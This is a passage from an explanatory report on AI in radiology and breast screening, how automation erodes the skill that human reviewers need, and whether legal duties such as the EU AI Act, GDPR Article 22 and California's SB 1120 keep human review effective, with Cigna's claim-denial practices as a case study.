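Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, offer a reason why AI could make radiologists more valuable before it replaces them. Their model uses the same multiplication that makes one bad step spoil an AI chain. A job has n tasks, and

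output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n.

The quality of each human task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. When AI takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a radiologist spends two hours a day on each of four equally important tasks: reading scans, relating them to the patient's history, advising other doctors and attending team meetings. If the quality of each task is set at 1, output, which is the product of the four qualities, is also 1. If AI reads scans equally well, the radiologist can spend two hours and 40 minutes on each of the other tasks. Their quality rises to 1.33 and output to 1.33³, or 2.37. Even if AI reads only half as well as the radiologist did, output rises to 1.19.

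| Tasks AI does | Human time per remaining task | Output if AI's quality is 1 | Quality AI needs in the latest task to keep output from falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 4 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 4 |

AI can take over the first task while doing it much worse than a person. It has to be four times as good as the radiologist originally was to take over the last one without reducing output. But automating the last task also saves the hospital the whole salary, so the hospital may accept lower output. Imas notes that a firm has much more reason to pay $10 million to automate a worker's last remaining task than to automate one of 20. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value.

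The numbers depend on how much extra time improves the work. Doubling the length of a team meeting, for example, does not make it twice as good. If quality rises only with the square root of time, AI has to be twice as good, rather than four times as good, to take over the last task. Hospitals may also redesign the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), Gans imagines one job that combines advising doctors with supervising the AI, and an alternative that splits these tasks between two people. He cautions that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible.

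The model does not explain radiologists' pay so far, because it requires AI to free up their time, and in most UK departments it has not. A shortage of radiologists is a simpler explanation. But the model does give a reason not to treat rising pay as a sign that their jobs are safe. If AI starts to save a lot of reading time, radiologists could earn much more for several years, and soon afterwards hospitals could need far fewer of them.

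### One reader instead of two

The best evidence for replacing a human reading with AI comes from breast screening. Traditionally, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

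*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

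| | With AI, one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers generally larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If we ignore extra readings to settle disagreements, this means about 88% of the women in the AI group had a single reader.

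The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, as ecancer reports, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity is less likely to be chance but harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 339 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. Screening with AI therefore found about 77 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 66 would probably have shown up in a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these groups. The trial also cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from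 choosing which women got two readers.

In this trial, only exceptional cases got a second reading, but a person still read every mammogram. Removing the last reader is riskier. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) estimates what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that AI classified as safe. At one setting, AI ruled out 85,220 mammograms, of which 223 showed cancer. Radiologists had found 141 of these cancers and missed 82. They had also missed 66 cancers in the mammograms that AI did not rule out. They might find some of those 66 if they had fewer images to read, but even finding all of them would not make up for missing the 141 they had found.

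Human readers found one cancer for about every 600 of the mammograms that AI would have ruled out. If a reading cost $20, finding each of these cancers would cost about $12,000, which many health systems would pay. AI could miss fewer cancers by ruling out fewer mammograms, but then it would save human readers less work.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software can already report some chest X-rays without a human reading them. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in March 2022. It writes the final report when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* reports that ChestLink could automate 15–40% of daily reporting.

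The upper figure of 40% looks ambitious. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation with 82,761 chest X-ray reports, of which 37,048 (45%) were normal. With that mix, ChestLink would have to sign off a third of the normal X-rays to automate 15% of reports, and nearly nine in ten to automate 40%.

Danish researchers have also tested the idea. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a test of ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Another Danish study used X-rays from 1,961 patients to estimate how often AI could rule out disease without adding errors. Its lead author, Louis Lind Plesner, told the Radiological Society of North America that AI tools can rule out disease with high confidence and write a normal report with no human in the loop.

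Even widespread use would save radiologists less time than these percentages suggest. A complex CT scan can take far longer to read than a plain X-ray, and radiologists report almost all complex scans themselves.

European certification also provides limited evidence on whether radiologists still read images because of the law. It has allowed one product to report without a radiologist for more than four years, and radiologists in Europe still have plenty of images to read. But it allows this only for normal chest X-rays, so it is little evidence of what hospitals would do if they could automate CT scans.

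### A delayed change

Hinton was closer to the truth about accuracy than about jobs. The evidence suggests that the change in how scans are read has been delayed, while the rest of the job is more secure. Screening programmes that use two readers can now remove many second readings without finding fewer cancers. Software can report some normal X-rays alone, and at least one large employer is waiting for permission to go further. The last human reader of a mammogram still finds cancers that AI would miss, but that advantage will shrink if AI improves. Advising other doctors and discussing patients with them should last longer, although this work would support fewer radiologists than the UK now says it needs.

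Employment figures may be slow to show this. UK hospitals' own staff read 62% of CT scans and 66% of MRI scans within their contracted hours. Hospitals pay for the rest through overtime and outside companies. Together with short-term staff, this cost £362 million in 2025. AI could therefore take over about a third of CT and MRI reading before it reduced the work that these hospitals' own radiologists do in their contracted hours.

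## How automation erodes the skill that review needs

A radiologist can catch a cancer that AI missed because of years spent reading scans, most of them easy. If AI takes over the easy scans, the radiologist gets less practice, and trainees lose the scans they would have learned on. Review can then get worse even if the hospital keeps its reviewers and they pay full attention.

Reviewers' skill is a stock that practice and training refill and disuse drains:

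skill next year = share of skill that survives × skill this year + skill gained from practice and training.

Automation can reduce the skill that review needs in two ways. Experts can lose their skill, which is called deskilling, and newcomers may never acquire it. A refresher course might restore an expert's skill fairly quickly, but a newcomer who never learned the work would have to learn it from scratch. The harm from newcomers' lack of skill also comes later, when the experts retire. Both problems differ from momentary inattention, which a break may cure.

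### Why a better checker leaves a weaker reserve

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, show in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* why a careful organisation might let its reviewers' skill decline. In their model, people and an automatic checker look for errors together, and the checker sometimes fails. The chance of catching an error depends on the total evidence available:

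detection rate = Φ(√(0.25 + human skill + strength of checker) − 1.645).

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The 0.25 is what people without special training can see, and 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%.

Suppose an organisation trains its staff and raises their skill from 2 to 3. With a weak checker of strength 2.25, detection rises from 68% to 76%. With a strong checker of strength 16, it rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%. The training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the strong checker buys less of it. When the checker is unavailable, the same training raises detection from 44% to 56%, but the organisation gives this benefit less weight because the checker is unavailable only some of the time.

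Gan and Gan calculate how much skill three otherwise identical organisations would keep after their checkers had worked for a long time.

| Strength of checker | Human skill kept | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

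The organisation with the best checker gives its staff no routine practice. When the checker fails, they do little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6% of errors. Retraining begins at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods, so the danger is greatest just after the failure.

These organisations foresee the loss of skill and bear the full consequences of every missed error, so their choice is not careless. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. The first organisation's choice is sensible if errors are no more common during failures than at other times. But a software update might disable the checker and introduce new faults at the same time, and the organisation would then miss a larger share of errors than the average suggests.

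The figures come from a simulation, not from real organisations. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools make expertise more valuable instead. For example, a tool might flag a shadow on a scan that only a specialist can interpret, which would give a hospital a reason to maintain more human skill.

### Why retraining comes too late

An organisation might plan to retrain people when the checker fails, but it still has to make decisions in the meantime. Suppose it needs one unit of skill, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. If it starts with exactly one unit, it has 0.9 units after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To have one unit left after three periods of decay, it has to start with

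1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372.

The reserve needed grows quickly with training time. If training took eight periods, the organisation would need 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.1 units. It could manage with less if trainees were already partway through, if outside experts could step in, or if it could postpone decisions. Reviewing without the checker may also slow the decay, because it gives reviewers practice. The 10% decay rate is invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

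### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience.

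Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

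The examinations with AI also raise doubts. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without AI at the same centres a few months earlier. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, by contrast, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. The drop could be chance, but it suggests that something besides unaided skill had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely moved, from 0.062 to 0.063, though these were too rare for the comparison to be conclusive.

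Three months is also a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, they may have developed a habit of waiting for the AI, and their detection could recover soon after they stop using it.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

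| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but probably not one as large as the Polish study found, as far as polyps can be compared with adenomas. The less experienced doctors might have improved anyway in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

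Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so AI's effect may have been stronger and may disappear once AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so he has little reason to defend one against the other. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2026) report that detection without AI held up in their own long-term study, but they urge caution because doctors used AI for some patients throughout.

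van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this "skill reallocation" harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their own work "hypothesis-generating". Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, likewise treats the Polish result as an early signal. It is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it does not establish that AI makes experienced doctors less skilled.

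### What newcomers learn when AI does the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and was not significantly faster. The difference was largest in debugging (finding and explaining faults in code), the skill a reviewer most needs. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them, which probably taught them to debug.

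How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four had it write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn.

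The experiment took about an hour, and most participants had been programming for at least four years. It therefore shows how experienced people learn a new tool, and is only weak evidence of what years of working this way would do to a beginner. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of skill with agents that do the whole job, because their users do not even have to work out what to ask.

Other experiments have found opposite average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, and the losses among people who asked for solutions instead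 of hints. The results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the learner still does the thinking. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or for solutions.

AI designed to teach may do better still. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than a control group when the guidance was off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

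### The missing junior loop

Even if AI can teach, firms may stop hiring people who still need to learn. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They argue that people become experts by doing routine work, and that AI is taking over the routine work juniors used to do. Firms then hire fewer juniors, and years later there are fewer experts to check what AI produces, just when there is more of it to check. Experts may speed this up by recording what they know as training data for AI, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse".

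The delay makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a profession has 10,000 experts. Each year 4% retire, and 400 juniors who started five years earlier replace them. If firms now hire half as many juniors, the number of experts stays the same for five years. It is still about 9,080 after ten years and falls to about 7,700 after 20. Hiring more juniors at that point would not increase the number of new experts for another five years.

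Entry-level hiring in 2025 and 2026 is the obvious place to look for the start of this loop, but a fall in junior jobs could have several causes. Firms hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive, when they are correcting for over-hiring, or when they move junior work abroad. Some may also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon. High interest rates should also reduce hiring for junior jobs that AI cannot do, whereas AI should reduce junior hiring relative to senior hiring within the same firm, mostly after the firm starts using AI. Even this second pattern would not be enough to establish a shortage of future reviewers, because AI might shorten the time it takes to become one.

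Evidence for the argument from radiology, translation and customer support is mixed. Young doctors in the UK still compete for radiology training. In translation, post-editing is passing to less experienced people, so newcomers still have work but get less practice at translating from scratch. They may therefore not develop the skill that review needs, even if junior hiring does not fall. In customer support, suggested replies from an AI assistant helped inexperienced agents most, which could lead firms to hire more beginners, but this does not show how well beginners would spot the assistant's mistakes.

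Catalini and colleagues also expect AI to make simulated practice much cheaper and help people master skills sooner. The loop is therefore a risk for professions where people learn only as a by-product of paid work, and it matters less where someone pays for training directly.

### Rules that require practice

Gan and Gan describe American rules that require nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots to practise regularly. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

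Some evidence supports insisting on recent practice. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand control better than the thinking skills manual flying requires. The second finding is a warning for reviewers, because their work is mostly thinking.

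But a rule that counts landings does not measure either skill. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, and three years later a government auditor found that the regulator had limited means of knowing how often they did. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it requires overseers to be competent but does not specify how they should stay competent.

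Simulation lets people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. For specific medical skills, simulators combined with deliberate practice have produced better results than traditional clinical training. But trainees can practise only the failures that someone has thought to include.

The simplest exercise is to do ordinary work with the AI switched off, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advises doctors to learn the basic procedure before using AI, and to monitor detection rates before, during and after its introduction. Its guidance, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because there is too little evidence. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution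 against deskilling right now".

### What practice costs and who pays

The insurer from earlier sections can illustrate the cost of keeping handlers in practice. It needed 20 handlers to read every letter, but only two when AI passed them one letter in ten. That saved 1,800 hours a month, or $108,000 at $60 an hour. If the other 18 handlers moved to different jobs in the company but each spent ten hours a month reading letters without AI, their practice would cost $10,800 a month, a tenth of the saving. The insurer could then call on them if the system failed. Whether ten hours is enough would depend on how fast the skill fades.

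Measuring how much skill handlers have lost is also expensive. According to Gan and Gan, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the skill lost in one period. At 20 minutes a letter, even that test would take 67 hours and cost $4,000 per handler. The insurer could reduce the cost by pooling results across handlers or testing them less often.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue in *When Not to Automate* that standard calculations of the return on automation ignore the loss of knowledge that staff gain through experience. Ignoring this loss can be costly, but automation can still be a good investment even after firms account for it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring the organisation with the best checker to catch at least half of all errors during any failure raises its costs by about 15%, which is still cheaper than using either of the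 weaker checkers.

The employer pays for simulators and practice hours, and may pass some of the cost on to customers. Practice on real cases can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, then for every 100 patients doctors examine without AI for practice, about eight more leave with an undetected adenoma. Many of these adenomas would be small, but practice on a simulator would not put patients at this risk.

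Employers have two reasons to spend too little on the skill that review needs. First, juniors can take their training to a competitor, so each firm would rather hire experts than train them. Second, when the checker fails, others may bear much of the harm. In the simulation, an organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and catches 23% of errors, rather than 50%, when the checker first fails. A rule that requires practice at every airline or power station avoids part of this problem, because none of them can undercut the others by skipping it.

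## Whether a legal duty can keep human review effective

A law can forbid firms to remove their reviewers, just as it can make every airline pay for practice. But a firm that has to keep a reviewer can still cut the time, information and authority the reviewer needs.

### What a firm can still cut

Suppose a law requires the insurer from earlier sections to have a handler sign every letter, and the insurer pays for only two handlers. Two handlers who hurry through every letter catch 12 of the 120 faulty ones, but they would catch 72 by carefully reading only the letters the system rates most doubtful. The law helps if the insurer would otherwise have dismissed both handlers, but it does harm if they would otherwise have read only the most doubtful letters with care.

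More time won't help a handler who sees the draft letter but not the plumber's invoice. It also won't help much if the handler needs a manager's permission to reject a draft and gets a poor appraisal for asking too often.

A rule can require presence (a person takes part), competence (the person can do the job) or measured performance (the person has been shown to catch errors). The main European rules and the American rules on medical claims require presence, competence or both, but none requires measured performance.

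### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be "enabled" to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

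Most of these requirements apply to the product. A developer could meet many of them with a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, even if nobody ever presses the button.

The organisations that use the systems have duties too. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. But they can organise their own resources as they choose, and the article sets no minimum time per case. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that the Act also does not specify how to verify that overseers could cope if an automated check became unavailable. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that firms tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have oversight.

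The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. If their mistakes are independent, two careful people who each catch 75% of wrong matches would together catch about 94%, while two who each catch 10% would together catch 19%, far fewer than one careful person would alone.

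Nobody can yet observe how firms behave under these duties, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

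### When a reviewer counts under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. People affected by such decisions also have the right to human intervention and the right to challenge the outcome.

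The article therefore doesn't require a reviewer for every decision. It gives firms a reason to employ one, because a decision that a person really makes is not solely automated. Courts and regulators then have to decide whether the person was really involved.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to close some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud as solely automated, as the barrister Turner (2023) explains. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it did not show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. The court had no examples or figures for drivers the staff had spoken to before making a final decision.

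The ruling means a firm may have to show what its reviewers did, not just that it had some. But a record of their work does not establish that they catch the software's mistakes, because staff could interview every driver and still believe the software every time.

Under the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers that the ICO contacted about automated recruitment thought they met this test, but it found that many did not. In its example, software rates candidates red, amber or green. A manager reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely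 automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review every score.

The volume of applications explains much of this. ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. One recruiter spending five minutes on each would need about 21 weeks. The ICO lets employers choose between real human involvement in every decision and full automation with safeguards, such as a right to contest the result. A firm that cannot do real review can therefore admit it, which it could not do under a rule that requires a person in every decision.

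### Doctors who must decide insurance claims

In many American states, a health insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. ProPublica reported in 2023 that regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use professional judgement. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has also barred AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional has to make that decision after considering the patient's clinical history and circumstances.

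SB 1120 therefore specifies who the reviewer must be and what the reviewer must consider. But it sets no minimum time for a review and does not require insurers to measure how often reviewers catch a wrong refusal.

| Rule | Presence | Competence | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required for high-risk systems | Required, along with training and authority | Not required |
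| GDPR, Article 22 | Needed to keep a decision from being solely automated, or when someone exercises the right to human intervention | Part of regulators' test for real involvement | Not required |
| California's SB 1120 | Required for denials based on medical necessity | Licence and relevant clinical competence | Not required |

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to check whether a test or procedure is on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. This simple matching doesn't need AI, but it raises the same question about human review. Former employees told ProPublica that when a claim didn't match the list, doctors signed the refusal in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and that 50 claims took ten seconds.

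Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours.

Former executives said that a refusal normally cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. Review therefore protected patients partly by making refusals expensive, whether or not the doctors caught many errors. PxDx removed most of that expense. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating that it would then refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Refusing those claims would have lost money if each refusal had still cost a few hundred dollars to process.

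Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care, because reviews take place after treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, in a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna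 Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge also accepted that three plaintiffs could not claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

In late August 2026, the California court had not decided whether PxDx broke the law. Two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides were still gathering evidence. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, with the last briefs on that question due in March 2027. The filing also mentions a similar case in Connecticut.

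Reviewers can also face less extreme pressure. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years, said she had been catching errors such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. By this account, Cigna's targets discouraged a competent reviewer from looking for errors.

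### Overseers who could have said no

People may fail to correct biased advice even when they are free to reject it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, describes an experiment in which 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked without AI, some had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned those with the biased AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

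The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the biased AI led them to discriminate against women. Yet they followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking its advice. They therefore lost much of the benefit of good predictions without filtering out the discrimination.

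However, the researchers paid participants for choosing applicants who did sums well or repaid more money, not for being fair. The biased AI also predicted this more accurately than the fair one (about 92% versus 85%). The experiment therefore shows what overseers do when rewarded for performance, and people whose job was to catch discrimination might do better. But many real overseers face similar incentives. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and recommends monitoring the results of decisions.

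An American experiment with 528 people found a similar pattern for race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often without AI, but adopted the AI's preference when it was moderately biased and resisted only slightly when it was severely biased.

Overriding an algorithm can also make decisions worse. Walter (2023) describes research on American judges who often overruled an algorithm's advice, when following it would have jailed considerably fewer people with no loss of public safety. Walter also cites an experiment in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias. That result supports the AI Act's emphasis on understanding a system, although people who notice a bias must still correct it.

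### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight most of them require. The rules then give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human will supposedly correct the errors. Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate and that their form of oversight works before the public decides whether to accept the algorithm.

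The claim about legitimacy is hard to test, since nobody knows which systems an agency would have rejected without the option of adding a reviewer. The ICO's findings on private employers give it some support. Because employers thought their managers were making the decisions, they had not put in place the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. Rejected candidates therefore had less protection than they would have had if the decisions had been openly automated.

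Green also argues that these rules shift responsibility from the people who choose a system to those who operate it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had little control, and so protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a situation for which automation had poorly prepared them.

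A doctor whose name appears on 60,000 refusals in a month could be in a similar position. Cigna's managers designed the process and tracked the doctors' speed, but patients saw a doctor's signature. The California plaintiffs sued the company and not the doctors, so the legal blame has not fallen on them. A law can reduce this risk by holding the firm liable when it gives reviewers too little time or authority.

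### What a named person can still offer

A human decision-maker may be worth having even without improving accuracy. A person can hear an appeal, answer for a decision and stop a system that is going wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read van Terheyden's records and found it justified.

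That case supports a right to independent review more than it supports requiring a signature on the original letter. But Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so appeals alone would leave most mistakes in place, as in customer support, where many people never report an error.

People inside a process can also reveal how it works. Former Cigna doctors told reporters what signing a batch involved, and Day described the pressure to work fast. A fully automated system would have had fewer such witnesses, although engineers and managers can speak out. According to Eurofound (2023), after the Uber ruling, trade secrets could not justify withholding information that drivers needed to understand decisions about them.

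A human reviewer slows a system down only if each decision takes some effort. If a doctor can refuse 50 claims in ten seconds, the law has done little to slow the system. The stop button that the AI Act requires could be more useful if someone knows when to press it and will not lose their job for doing so.

### Requiring a signature or requiring detection

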